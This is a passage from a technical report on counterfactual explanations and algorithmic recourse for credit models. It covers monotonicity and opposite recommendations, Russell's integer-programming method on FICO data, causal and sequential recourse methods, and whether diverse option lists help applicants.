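Both factors are positive, so the score goes up and the record stays approved. The decrease was therefore needless. By the same argument, every increase is needless when the weight is negative, and every change is needless when the weight is zero. A counterfactual without needless changes raises only features with positive weights and lowers only features with negative weights, so two such counterfactuals never move the same feature in opposite directions.

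The lender approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least 40. An applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 1 could earn 20 more and spend the savings, for a score of exactly 40. Earning 20 more and keeping the savings would give a score of 42, so the advice to save less is unnecessary.

The proof uses only one property of the linear model, which is that raising feature j never turns an approval into a refusal, whatever the other features are. A model with this property is monotonically increasing in j. If an approved counterfactual lowers j, restoring j to its original value keeps the approval, so the decrease is unnecessary. The proof therefore also applies to neural networks and random forests with this property, however the other features interact. The property must hold for all values of the other features because the counterfactual may have changed those too.

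This also limits methods that replace a complicated model with a linear approximation around the applicant's record. Even if the original model accepts both shorter and longer loans, the approximation gives loan length a single weight, so it can recommend only one of them.

### Refused middles and interactions

The converse also holds. Suppose one counterfactual raises j, another lowers it, and both changes are needed. Undoing either change leads to a refusal, so raising j helps when the other features have their values from the first counterfactual, and lowering it helps when they have their values from the second.

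If those other values are the same in both counterfactuals, the model approves low and high values of j but refuses the applicant's current value, which lies between them. This happens in leaves A and C, where the bank accepts terms of up to 12 months or above 36 but refuses this applicant anything in between.

If the other values differ, the cause may instead be an interaction, in which one feature determines whether raising or lowering another helps. Suppose a bank considers a loan's term in years, a, and whether the borrower's car secures it, b. It approves unsecured loans (b = 0) of at least 8 years, because the payments are low, and secured loans (b = 1) of at most 2 years, because the car loses value. An applicant asks for a 5-year unsecured loan.

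| Record | a | b | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 5 | 0 | Refuse |
| Lengthen the loan | 8 | 0 | Approve |
| Shorten the loan and offer the car | 2 | 1 | Approve |
| Offer the car only | 5 | 1 | Refuse |
| Shorten the loan only | 2 | 0 | Refuse |

The last two rows show that every change in the second action is needed. Yet neither kind of loan has a middle range of terms that is refused while both shorter and longer terms are approved, because a longer term never hurts an unsecured application and a shorter term never hurts a secured one.

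An additive model scores an applicant by adding up separate curves, one for each feature, so it has no interactions. It can give one applicant opposite advice about a feature only if that feature's curve dips, so that the applicant's current value scores lower than some value on each side. Barocas and colleagues imagine a curve with a hump instead, in a model that has learned to favour people with two to four years in their current job over those with five or more. Someone with one year would need more and someone with six would need fewer, but no single person would get both recommendations. In their other example, debt and income interact, so extra debt counts against an applicant on a low income but in favour of one on a higher income. One person could then be advised either to owe less or to earn more and owe more.

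An applicant who compromises between two opposite recommendations may be refused. For example, halfway between terms of 12 and 37 months is 24.5 months, which the bank refuses. Other lists don't carry this risk in a linear model, because a record halfway between two approved records has the average of their scores, so the model approves it too. An applicant can therefore compromise between "mostly more income" and "mostly more savings".

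Finding opposite moves in a list doesn't prove that either situation exists. Němeček and colleagues compare several methods on one refused applicant in the German Credit data. DiCE's most plausible counterfactual doubled the size of the loan, while one from PROPLACE, a method that looks for records in a plausible region, cut it to less than a third. Both changed at least five features. LiCE got the applicant approved by changing a single feature, which was neither the amount nor the duration, so the two changes in amount may be unnecessary. Putting the original amount back into each record and querying the model again would show whether they are.

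### A search over numbers and codes

Laugel and colleagues cite Russell's method as an example in which one counterfactual may recommend increasing a feature and another may recommend decreasing it. But Russell designed the method for linear classifiers, where counterfactuals can't recommend opposite changes to a numeric feature. The discrepancy comes from how the method treats features that mix numbers with codes.

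The FICO home-loan data contain many such features. The months since the last delinquency, or missed payment, can take the codes −7 for "condition not met", −8 for no usable accounts or inquiries, and −9 for no credit-bureau record.

Russell therefore splits each feature into a numeric variable, c, and a set of on/off variables, one for each code and one for "this feature is a number". Němeček and colleagues restate the constraints for a single feature as follows:

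- Σₖ dₖ + d_num = 1
- c = F · d_num − l + u
- 0 ≤ l ≤ (F − L) · d_num
- 0 ≤ u ≤ (U − F) · d_num

Here dₖ is 1 if the feature has code k, d_num is 1 if it is a number, L and U are the lowest and highest numbers allowed, F is the current number, and l and u are the decrease and increase from F. For a person with 3 months since the last delinquency and an upper limit of 83, a move to 83 means d_num = 1 and u = 80. A move to −7 sets dₖ to 1 for that code, so d_num has to be 0, which forces l and u to be 0. If the feature currently holds a code, F is the median of the numbers in the data, so that switching to a number gives a typical value.

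Russell calls the region that these constraints enclose the "mixed polytope". The 23 FICO features become 56 variables. The search for the nearest counterfactual is then an integer program:

minimise Σ wᵢ(lᵢ + uᵢ) + the cost of any code changes, subject to the score reaching the wanted side of the threshold

The weights wᵢ are inverse median absolute deviations, as in Wachter and colleagues' distance, but calculated without the coded values. The on/off variables must be exactly 0 or 1, because otherwise the solver could reach the threshold by switching a code half on. The older approach would have avoided this problem by running a separate search for every combination of codes, which Russell estimates would take about 4 million searches.

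Russell multiplies the standard deviation by a constant so that codes and numbers share a scale. The formula for this constant gives 0.67, but the paper mistakenly prints its reciprocal, 1.48. If the program used 1.48, it penalized moves to a code less than half as much as it should have, and the search would have favoured them, which may matter for diversity.

Each change adds to the total that the solver minimizes, so the optimal solution never includes a needless one. The proof for linear models shows that the solver therefore never changes a numeric feature in the direction that, given its weight, moves the score away from the desired outcome.

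### Rules that force a new explanation

After each explanation, the method restricts the features that it changed:

- If a feature moved to a code, later explanations can't use that code for the feature, but they can use its other codes.
- If a feature moved from a code to a number, later explanations can't make that switch.
- If a feature moved from one number to another, later explanations can't change the number, but they can switch the feature to a code.

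The method adds these rules one at a time and immediately drops any rule that leaves the program with no solution. The search stops when a new explanation matches the previous one. These rules apply to single features and their states, whereas the constraint that Ustun and colleagues add bars one exact set of features.

Russell tried the method on the five law students from the 2017 paper, using a logistic regression that predicts whether first-year grades will be above or below average. A race code of 1 means the student identified as Black.

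| Student | LSAT | Grade average | Race code | Prediction | Explanations, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0 | 3.1 | 0 | Above | LSAT 33.9; or grade average 2.5; or race code 1 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 3.7 | 0 | Above | LSAT 32.3; or race code 1 |
| 3 | 28.0 | 3.3 | 1 | Below | LSAT 31.6 and race code 0 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 2.4 | 1 | Below | LSAT 38.8 and race code 0 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 2.7 | 0 | Below | LSAT 36.4 |

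To build the first student's list, the search lowers the LSAT score, and a rule then freezes that score. Next it lowers the grade average, which a second rule freezes, and then it changes the race code. Banning that last change would leave nothing to alter, so the method drops the ban, gets the same explanation again and stops.

The third and fourth students, who are both Black, each have only one explanation, which changes both the LSAT score and race. If the method followed its written rules, it must have tried keeping race fixed and found no solution, so no scores within the allowed range would have raised either student's predicted result above average. This fits Russell's remark that classifiers trained on these data typically predict below-average results for any Black student, regardless of exam scores.

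The lists for the first two students also reveal the bias, since changing only their race code would lower the prediction. Wachter and colleagues' search returned a single nearest counterfactual, which showed the role of race only for the Black students. Only 6% of the people in the data identified as Black, so the distance measure penalized changes to race heavily, and the search changed the exam score instead. Diversity helped expose a fault in the model here, although no feature in any list moves in both directions.

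### From 3 months to −7 and to 83

The FICO results contain what looks like the pattern in the review. For three refused applicants, an early explanation changes the months since the last delinquency to −7, and a later one in the same list changes them to a high number:

| Current value | An early explanation | A later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −7 | 83 |
| 1 | −7 | 83 |
| 9 | −7 | 52 |

The method's rules produce these pairs. The early explanation moves the feature to a code, so the method bans that code but still allows a change in the number. Once it bans both, only other codes remain, and the last explanations for the second and third applicants use −8 and −9. The changes in each pair have opposite signs only because −7 is treated as a number. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (Hind, Wei and Zhang, 2020) examined repayment rates in the same data, concluded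 that −7 most likely means no delinquency in the past seven years, and replaced it with 84 months. On that scale, the first applicant's two options are 84 and 83, and both mean going about seven years without missing a payment.

A general rule that −7 means "a long time ago" would also be wrong. The code occurs in one other feature, the number of months since the last credit inquiry (a lender's check of someone's credit record). Hind and colleagues found that −7 there means the person had an inquiry within the past seven days, which the feature leaves out of its count, and they replaced it with 0. The code therefore belongs at the top of one scale and at the bottom of the other, so a program that reads directions from these data needs a separate rule for each feature.

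The review's description therefore doesn't match the method. Its summary table is closer, listing "Rerun & exclusion of the previous results". The written rules ban states, so once an explanation has raised a numeric feature, they block lowering it as well as raising it further. Rewriting the rules to ban only the direction already used wouldn't produce opposite advice either. With increases banned, the solver could lower the feature, but in a linear model this would incur a penalty and push the score the wrong way.

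Laugel and colleagues say the same principle applies to FastAR, which takes small steps in different directions until it reaches a counterfactual. But steps within one search can offset each other. If savings go up by 2 and later down by 1, the advice is to save 1 more. Whether two recommendations are opposites therefore depends on their net changes.

### Why the late explanations grow

Russell prints the complete lists for two similar applicants whom the model scored as "bad". Besides becoming less diverse, the late explanations get much longer, as the number of changed features in each one shows:

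| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Second applicant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 13 | |

The cost formula accounts for much of this. In a linear model, changing a numeric feature adds a fixed amount to the cost for each point of score gained. Once the codes are settled, the solver starts with the numeric feature that adds the least cost per point. If that feature reaches its limit before the score reaches the threshold, the solver starts on the one with the next lowest cost per point, so at most one numeric feature ends up between its old value and its limit. In the second applicant's third explanation, recent inquiries fall from 4 to 0, the used share of the credit limit falls from 89% to 0, and only the count of satisfactory accounts, which rises from 25 to 48, stops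 partway. As the rules remove the features that give the most score for their cost, the solver has to push many weak ones to their limits.

The fifth explanation in each list is shorter than the others but no more useful. It changes only the average age of the person's accounts, from 78 months to 298 for one applicant and from 37 months to 352, or more than 29 years, for the other.

Many of the explanations also describe records that can't exist. Russell calls the counterfactuals "coherent" because each feature, taken separately, has a possible value. But −9 means that the applicant has no bureau record at all. After Hind and colleagues removed the 588 applicants for whom every feature was −9, no −9 remained in any feature other than the external risk score. Twelve of the 17 explanations in the two lists assign −9 to at least one of those other features while leaving the rest of the credit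 record in place, so nobody could follow them, however different they are.

### What monotonicity requirements rule out

FICO published the data for a challenge to build explainable credit models, and required the predicted risk to move in a fixed direction as certain features increase. The open-source toolkit AI Explainability 360 reproduces FICO's list of required directions. Of the 23 features, ten must lower the predicted risk as they increase, including the months since the last delinquency, and six must raise it, including the number of recent inquiries. Two have a required direction for some of their values. The other five, such as the total number of accounts and the share that are instalment loans, have no constraint.

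By the proof above, counterfactual explanations for a model that meets these requirements can't recommend opposite changes to the constrained features, but they still can for the other five.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) calls such constraints essential for making lending models interpretable and for meeting legal requirements. Banks' traditional hand-built scoring models satisfied them, but common machine-learning methods don't automatically. In *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023), an additive neural network trained on the FICO data without constraints violated the requirement for recent delinquency, while a constrained version met it. Outside credit, TensorFlow's *shape constraints for ethics*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library, shows that a model predicting who will pass the bar exam can easily penalize a higher LSAT score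 or grade average. In *Trusted AI*, Zoldi writes that FICO prevents such faults in its own neural networks by adding constraints to their training.

Someone also has to choose the directions correctly. The list that the toolkit reproduces requires risk to fall as a person has more accounts that were ever 60 or 90 days overdue. This is almost certainly a mistake, and *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) uses the opposite direction for both features.

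Russell reports that the trained model violated none of the monotonicity constraints mentioned in the paper, which gives missed payments as its example. But the printed explanations suggest that it violated others. Three refused applicants could reach a "good" score partly by raising their number of inquiries in the past six months, not counting the last week, from 1 to 6, from 0 to 4 and from 4 to 13. The solver makes no needless changes, so more of these inquiries must improve the model's score, although FICO requires the opposite. The last explanation in each long list also reduces the months since the person last opened an account to 0, although more months should mean less risk.

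A linear model can still produce contradictory advice, as the inquiry counts show. The data contain a second count that includes the last week, and two of the three lists lower that count to reach a "good" score, from 1 to 0 and from 4 to 0. The two counts are nearly identical, so a regression can give them opposite weights without losing much accuracy. The applicant with 1 inquiry then gets one explanation that recommends fewer inquiries and another that recommends more. The increase is also impossible, since it would leave the applicant with 6 inquiries before the last week but only 1 in total. Comparing directions one feature at a time would miss this contradiction, but a lender could catch it by grouping features that measure the same thing and checking their directions together.

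### Choice, fault or confusion

When two counterfactuals without needless changes move a constrained feature in opposite directions, one of them must show that the model breaks the requirement. The applicant can prove this by putting the feature back to its old value in that counterfactual, which gives a second record, and the model treats the two records in the wrong order. Russell suggests using counterfactuals to contest decisions in this way. If an explanation shows that a missed payment 7 months ago would have been better than one 15 months ago, the model has violated FICO's requirement. A single counterfactual is enough here because the required direction is known. Even if nobody has decided which direction is right, an opposite pair proves that the model isn't monotonic in the feature.

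Advice to earn less would reveal a fault in the model, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that a real credit model would ever learn such a relationship or that a lender could use it. With the loan term, however, short and long loans can both be safe for separate reasons. A monotonicity constraint under which longer terms never hurt an application would force the bank either to refuse the short loans it now accepts or to approve the medium-length loans it considers risky. For a feature like this, opposite recommendations give the applicant a real choice, and the applicant should see both.

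People may misread these counterfactuals. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that applicants assume monotonicity. A woman who learns that she needs to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000 will assume that $20,000 would also do. The paper illustrates how a random forest can break this assumption, so that an applicant who works more hours than the counterfactual recommends loses the approval again. The counterfactual does not show this. People also approach a target gradually and may miss or overshoot it, which without monotonicity could leave them worse off than when they started, as Barocas and colleagues point out.

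Günther and colleagues propose that lenders add an "explanation card" stating the limits within which the advice holds. They call an approved region monotonically increasing in a feature if raising that feature by any amount, from any record in the region, keeps the approval. Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 marks. Larger savings are also fine, according to the card, but the advice is no longer valid if the applicant opens a checking account.

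The same approach would make opposite advice much safer. Any longer term also works in leaf C, and any shorter term also works in leaf A. The bank could therefore replace its separate suggestions of 12 and 37 months with a statement that it would approve a loan of up to 12 months or of at least 37, and would refuse anything in between unless the applicant's income or savings rose enough. For the car loan, it would have to state each term with its condition, at least 8 years without the car as security or at most 2 years with it. An applicant who saw only "8 years" and "2 years" might offer the car and ask for 8, which the bank would refuse.

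## When a changed feature is not an action: causes and order

An applicant can ask for a shorter loan without altering anything else in the record, but few other features can be changed alone. A better-paid job usually brings higher savings, and it resets the time the person has spent in their current job. This report has so far treated an action as the difference between two records, as if a person could set each feature separately. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that people instead get recourse by intervening in the world, and that the effects of an intervention can spread to features the person never touched. Two counterfactuals that change different features can therefore describe the same plan, and two that change the same features can describe different plans.

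### One intervention, two changed features

Karimi and colleagues use structural causal models, which have one equation for each feature. The equation calculates the feature from its direct causes and a background term for everything else that affects it, such as a person's habits. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value. The other equations still hold, so features that depend on the altered one change too.

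Suppose savings rise by 0.2 for each unit of salary, both in thousands of pounds:

savings = 0.2 × salary + u

An applicant has a salary of 20 and savings of 1. Three steps predict what a raise to 30 would do:

1. Work out the applicant's background term. Since 1 = 0.2 × 20 + u, u is −3.
2. Set salary to 30.
3. Recalculate savings with the same u, which gives 0.2 × 30 − 3 = 3.

So a single intervention, earning 10 more, changes two features. A record with a salary of 32 and savings of 1 differs from the applicant's current one in only one feature, but reaching it exactly would take two interventions. A raise to 32 would bring savings to 3.4, so the applicant would also have to get rid of 2.4.

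Suppose a lender approves anyone whose salary plus twice their savings is at least 34. All three of these records pass:

| Record | Salary | Savings | Features changed | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 3 | 2 | Earn 10 more |
| Q | 32 | 1 | 1 | Earn 12 more and hold savings at 1 |
| R | 24 | 5 | 2 | Earn 4 more and save 3.2 beyond what the raise adds |

P and Q differ on both features, so they get the highest possible count-diversity, and they have different feature sets. But the lender would also approve a salary of 32 with savings of 3.4, so the applicant has no reason to hold savings down, even though doing so might take little effort (Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that spending money is easier than saving it). Without that step, Q recommends the same action as P with a larger raise. P and R share a feature set and a direction pattern, but only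 R requires deliberate saving. R would suit someone who can't get a large raise but has a car to sell.

Counting changed features therefore overstates the difference between P and Q and understates the difference between P and R. The usual check for needless changes doesn't correct this, because putting savings back to 1 in P would lead to a refusal. The check therefore counts two necessary changes, although the applicant only has to make one of them. A search for the sparsest record would return Q.

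A better check undoes one intervention at a time, recalculates the features that depend on it, and queries the model. This removes the intervention that holds savings fixed from Q and keeps both interventions in R. The remaining interventions give two pieces of advice: "earn more" for P and Q, and "earn a little more and save" for R.

### What goes wrong when advice ignores causes

In Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera's example, a lender requires salary plus five times the bank balance to reach $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. Ordinary counterfactuals recommend a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also brings the balance to $28,000, and together these just meet the requirement. The paper measures effort by dividing each change by the feature's range, and by this measure the raise takes about half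 the effort of saving another $5,000.

Side effects can also work against a person. The same paper gives the example of farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at a higher altitude. If each 100 metres of elevation lowers the temperature by 1°C, the colder air may cancel the gain and leave the prediction unchanged.

The paper proves that, apart from special cases, a person who changes just the features that differ between the factual and the counterfactual reaches that counterfactual only if none of those features affects any other. Otherwise the person ends up with a different record. In the salary example, this record is better than the promised one because the lender never penalises extra savings, so the advice works but requires more change than necessary. In the rice example, the advice may fail.

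A second result is that the best set of interventions never takes more effort than the actions taken from a counterfactual, because a search over interventions can always choose those same actions. The paper tests how much effort this saves on German Credit, using four features (gender, age, the amount of credit and the repayment period). For a man of 32 who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the ordinary search recommended waiting six years. The causal search recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. The second recommendation changes three features through two interventions and takes 42% less effort.

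Across 50 refused applicants, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort than causal ones with a logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. These estimates are reliable only if the equations that the researchers fitted to the data by linear regression are right.

### When nobody knows the causal model

Lenders, however, rarely know how one feature affects another. Data about past applicants aren't enough to determine this, because several causal models can fit the same data. According to the survey by Karimi and colleagues, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) showed that no method can guarantee recourse unless the causal relations are fully specified.

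Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera accept the objection but reply that it applies to every method that gives advice. Treating the changes in a counterfactual as actions also assumes a causal model, in which features don't affect each other or people can hold them fixed without effort. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ordinary counterfactuals avoid causal assumptions, but it doesn't make a guessed causal model safe to use.

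In the salary example, a wrong guess about how savings respond to salary could lead to a second refusal. Earning 10 more is enough only if savings rise by at least 0.1 for each extra unit of salary. If they rise by 0.05, the applicant ends up with a salary of 30 and savings of 1.5, a total of 33, and the lender refuses again. A raise to 32 is enough whatever the rate, provided savings don't fall. The salary in the ordinary counterfactual may be 2 higher than necessary, but a lender unsure about the rate might reasonably prefer to recommend it.

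Partial knowledge is easier to get. A lender may know that a degree takes time without knowing how a raise affects savings. The lender can then reject a counterfactual in which someone gains a doctorate and stays the same age, but can't tell whether P requires one intervention or two, because that depends on the size of the effect.

Partial knowledge can also reveal false options. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera separate features that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from features that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score. A list might present "raise your credit score" and "pay off your debts" as alternatives that change different features. If paying off debts is the applicant's only way to raise the score, the list contains only one option. If the search instead treated the score as fixed, like a birthplace, it would reject the record that the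 applicant would reach by paying off the debts.

### One feature, several acts

Even a correct causal model of the features may not describe what people do. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone told to increase their income could look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours, each with different side effects. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands to twice their years in their current job, and requires a total of 40. One applicant earns 28 thousand and has been in their job for four years. The two sparsest counterfactuals are to earn 4 thousand more or to stay two more years.

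| Act | Income | Years in job | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 4 | 36 | Refuse |
| Work more hours for 4 more | 32 | 4 | 40 | Approve |
| Take a new job that pays 5 more | 33 | 0 | 33 | Refuse |
| Stay one more year and get a raise of 2 | 30 | 5 | 40 | Approve |

An applicant told to "earn 4 more" could choose any of these acts, but the phrase correctly describes only the extra hours. The new job pays more than the counterfactual requires and still leads to a refusal. Staying for a raise requires a smaller change in each feature than the two counterfactuals suggest, because both features improve together. Neither of the two feature sets in the list matches the act that many applicants would find easiest.

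Barocas and colleagues add that the time a change takes can determine which advice is useful. If an applicant could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying six months longer, and a raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait. They also warn that people can change a feature in ways the lender did not intend, such as borrowing money from a relative when told to save more.

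Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera recognise part of this problem. They allow for interventions that add to a feature without cutting its link to its causes, such as when someone borrows from family while still saving part of their salary. They also note that a new job can change income and length of employment at once, but leave such joint interventions to later work. A lender needs a list of acts and their effects on the record to tell whether two recommendations involve different acts.

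### When earlier steps make later ones easier

Naumann and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation*, start from such a list, which someone has to write by hand. Each act sets one feature and may change others. Getting a degree, for example, raises a person's education level and their age. The method looks for sequences of acts that lead to approval, and calculates the cost of each act as

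cost = effort × multiplier

The multiplier lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the person's record just before the action, so earlier steps can make later ones easier.

In one example, a person plans to get a degree, move to the United States and become a developer. The degree costs half as much outside the US. The cost of changing jobs is multiplied by the average of two numbers, one for living in the US and one for having a degree. Each number is 0.5 if the condition holds and 1 if it doesn't.

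| Order | Multiplier for degree | Multiplier for job | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move, change job, take degree | 1 | 0.75 | 27.5 |
| Take degree, move, change job | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5 |

Both orders lead to the same record, but the second takes less effort because the person gets the degree first, then moves, then changes jobs.

In a longer version of the plan, the person cuts their working hours to study and restores them afterwards. The first and last records show the same hours, so hours aren't in the feature set and don't count towards the l0 distance. But living on a lower income for several years might be the hardest part. Two plans could differ in this way but have the same end point, so comparing their final records wouldn't reveal the difference.

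To find several sequences, Naumann and Ntoutsi minimise the total cost, the distance between the first and last records, and, separately for each feature, the number of times it changes. The list is the Pareto front for these measures, so a plan based on education can stay on it without having a lower total cost than one based on working hours. A thorough search removes an idle step, because the same plan without it scores better. A step that isn't needed for approval can still remain if it lowers the cost of later steps enough.

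Naumann and Ntoutsi's method found a median of seven sequences per person for 100 people from the Adult data and four for 85 applicants in German Credit. An earlier method, SYNTH, returned one sequence per person and used only five of the available actions on German Credit, while Naumann and Ntoutsi's method used all of them. But these action counts pool everyone's sequences, so they don't show how much the options varied within one applicant's list. The researchers also chose the multipliers themselves, and they could not construct a meaningful set for German Credit.

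### Charging only for what is left to do

Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, handle order differently. Their method, OrdCE, doesn't alter the price of a later step. It subtracts whatever the earlier steps have already achieved. If aₖ is the total change required in the k-th feature, the change still left to make is

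Δₖ = aₖ − Σ (effect of feature l on feature k) × Δₗ, summed over all earlier steps l

In an invented credit dataset with five features, each extra point of job skill raises income by 6. OrdCE recommends raising job skill by 1 and then income by 6. The first step already produces the income increase, so the second requires a further change of 6 − 6 × 1 = 0, and the person only has to improve their skill. Like record P, this counterfactual changes two features through one intervention. A search that ignored order recommended raising income by 5 directly.

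OrdCE minimises the ordinary distance plus a weight, γ, times the sum of the remaining changes. The ordinary distance still counts the change in both features, including the one that changes without a separate action. If γ is too small, OrdCE may therefore recommend raising income directly even when training would be easier.

OrdCE's method for choosing an order also has a weakness. In another example from the same data, the person has to raise their income by 4, their daily working time by 1 hour and their health score by 3. An extra hour of work raises income by 4 and lowers the health score by 0.5.

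| Order | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, income, health | Hours +1 | Income 0 | Health +3.5 |
| Health, hours, income | Health +3 | Hours +1 | Income 0 |

OrdCE selects the second order because it requires 0.5 less improvement in health. But the extra hour would then lower the health score again, leaving it 2.5 above its old value instead of 3. The formula leaves this out because it treats a feature as fixed once the person has changed it. In effect, it assumes that keeping a feature constant requires no effort, which is the assumption that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera criticise in ordinary counterfactuals.

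On four real datasets, Kanamori and colleagues compared OrdCE with a simpler method that first picks the changes and then orders them one step at a time. OrdCE had a lower, and therefore better, average score every time. For a neural network on the FICO data, the average was 1.57 for OrdCE and 3.35 for the simpler method. The scores are calculated from the same estimated causal effects that OrdCE uses in its minimisation, so they test the optimisation and don't measure whether people would find the recommended orders easier.

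OrdCE returns one plan per person. Its integer program accepts further constraints, so a lender could forbid the first plan and solve again, as Ustun and colleagues do. The lender would do better to forbid the steps that require effort than all the changed features. Otherwise, the second plan might recommend the same training, with a minor change added to make the feature set different.

### Are two orders two actions?

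If an action is only the difference between two records, then two orders of steps with the same end point are the same action. For many plans, it is sensible to treat them as the same. Kanamori and colleagues give the example of someone who has to raise their education, job skill and working hours. Education affects job skill, but working hours affect neither, so the person can increase their hours before, between or after the other two steps at the same cost. OrdCE therefore merges these three orders into one plan, "education, then job skill, with longer hours at any point".

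Where the order affects the cost, the higher-cost order usually isn't a useful alternative either. In the example of the degree and the move, an adviser would recommend the order that costs 22.5. Naumann and Ntoutsi's search would also select that order, because both orders have the same end point and change each feature equally often, so it can rank them only by cost.

However, a single cost can leave out reasons to prefer one order over another. Someone whose partner has already found work in the US might prefer to move first, even though the degree would then cost more. Someone who has to stop halfway would have a degree under one order and a new home under the other. Some orders also take longer, which matters if the lender's standards change in the meantime. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) addresses changing standards by learning from candidates' behavior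 what score to aim for, whereas most methods aim for the last known threshold.

So a list should include two orders separately when some people would have good reason to choose each. A lender should also query the model after every step before listing either order. If the degree alone would secure approval, the move and the new job are unnecessary, and the order no longer matters.

### Small steps and chance

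*Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models* (Verma, Hines and Dickerson, 2021) presents FastAR, a method that breaks a plan into small steps that each change one feature directly. It treats recourse as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices with uncertain results, in which the state is the person's current record. Each step has a cost and leads to a new record, sometimes changing other features as well. For instance, moving up one level of education might have a 50% chance of moving the person into the next age group. The lender can supply a full causal model or only simple rules, such as that age never falls.

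FastAR uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses the next step for any record. A step that reaches an approved record earns 100 points. Any other step earns the model's estimated probability of approval, minus a penalty for taking the step and another for moving away from realistic records. Once trained, the policy can produce recommendations for new applicants without another search, in less than a tenth of a second each on all three test datasets.

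FastAR's steps can lead one person to different end points, but much of that difference may be luck. Verma and colleagues illustrate the method with a 25-year-old cleaner who earns 20,000 and left education after high school. After taking a degree, this person might become a clerk at 28 earning 60,000, or a technician at 29 earning 80,000. The two records differ on three of four features, a count-diversity of 0.75. Some of the difference comes from how long the degree takes and what the new job pays, neither of which the person can choose. Both records are forecasts of where the same plan, taking a degree, might lead, so the person still has only one option.

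*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) adds another source of chance, which is that people may carry out the recommended steps imperfectly. This uncertainty can matter when someone compares plans, because an easy plan that often fails is a different option from a harder one that rarely does, even if both aim for the same record. *SafeAR* (2023) accounts for this kind of risk when training the policy. The person needs to know how the plans differ in risk, which a list of possible end points doesn't show.

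The policy may also make random choices of its own, so repeated runs could produce plans that really do involve different steps. Nothing guarantees this, however. Suppose the policy chooses plan A with probability p and plan B otherwise. The chance that ten runs include both is

1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰

This is 99.8% when the plans are equally likely, 40% when p is 0.95 and about 10% when p is 0.99. Training tends to raise p, because FastAR's reward favours the best plan and includes no bonus for differing from earlier ones. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which compares FastAR with a method designed for diversity, also notes that FastAR can easily produce several outputs but is trained to find one optimal counterfactual per person.

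Verma and colleagues did not measure diversity. Their results suggest that plans from repeated runs could not differ much, since FastAR changed an average of 1.22 features on German Credit and 1.00 on Adult. On Adult it changed no categorical features, so each plan changed a single number. To be sure of a second option, a lender would have to block the steps of the first plan and run the policy again. A policy trained without blocked steps might then choose badly, so the lender would probably need to block some steps during training.

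## Whether sets of different actions help people

A lender has to run extra searches and checks to find a second option that really differs from the first. That effort is worthwhile only if people who get several different actions do better than people who get one action, or several versions of it. There is an argument that they do, along with some simulations, but there are few experiments. As Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) note in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, a survey of over 100 methods for generating counterfactuals found that researchers had tested only 21% of them on users.

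### The argument from unknown needs

Laugel and colleagues make the fullest case for diverse sets. It has four premises:

1. Lenders don't know what an applicant needs, and needs differ between applicants.
2. Applicants can pick the option that suits them and ignore the rest.
3. They can do this only if they can see how the options differ.
4. Options that change different features differ in a way applicants can see and care about. Options that only have different feature values often don't.

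*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that two people with identical records can have different preferences, because their past experiences shape what they are willing to do and the record leaves most of that out. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what lay users want from explanations, said they would like to set their own constraints, such as a budget. PEAR, the method in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, has a person choose among a few options and uses the choice to refine its estimate of their costs. A lender that doesn't know what a person needs therefore has reason to ask questions as well as to offer a list. Asking also requires different options, since a choice between two near-copies would reveal very little about the person's costs.

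The premise about visible differences is aimed at sets that vary in technical qualities, such as how common similar records are in the training data. Applicants can't see these qualities by looking at the options, but a lender could add labels. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* lets people choose how likely their recommendation is to fail, with lower risk requiring more effort. The recommended record doesn't show this risk, but many applicants would want to know it, so a difference that has to be explained can still matter.

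Preferring different actions to different values is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions, such as the choice between "mostly more income" and "mostly more savings". Laugel and colleagues accept that different values can substitute for different actions when a lender knows nothing about the person. They also make an exception for debugging. An engineer looking for faults in a model wants to know where its threshold lies and how much each feature counts, and approved records scattered along the threshold show this even if they all amount to the same advice.

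Finding out whether applicants choose well requires experiments. Even if they do, a lender can't work out from the argument how many more people a varied list would help, because that depends on what stops people from using an option.

### What three options are worth

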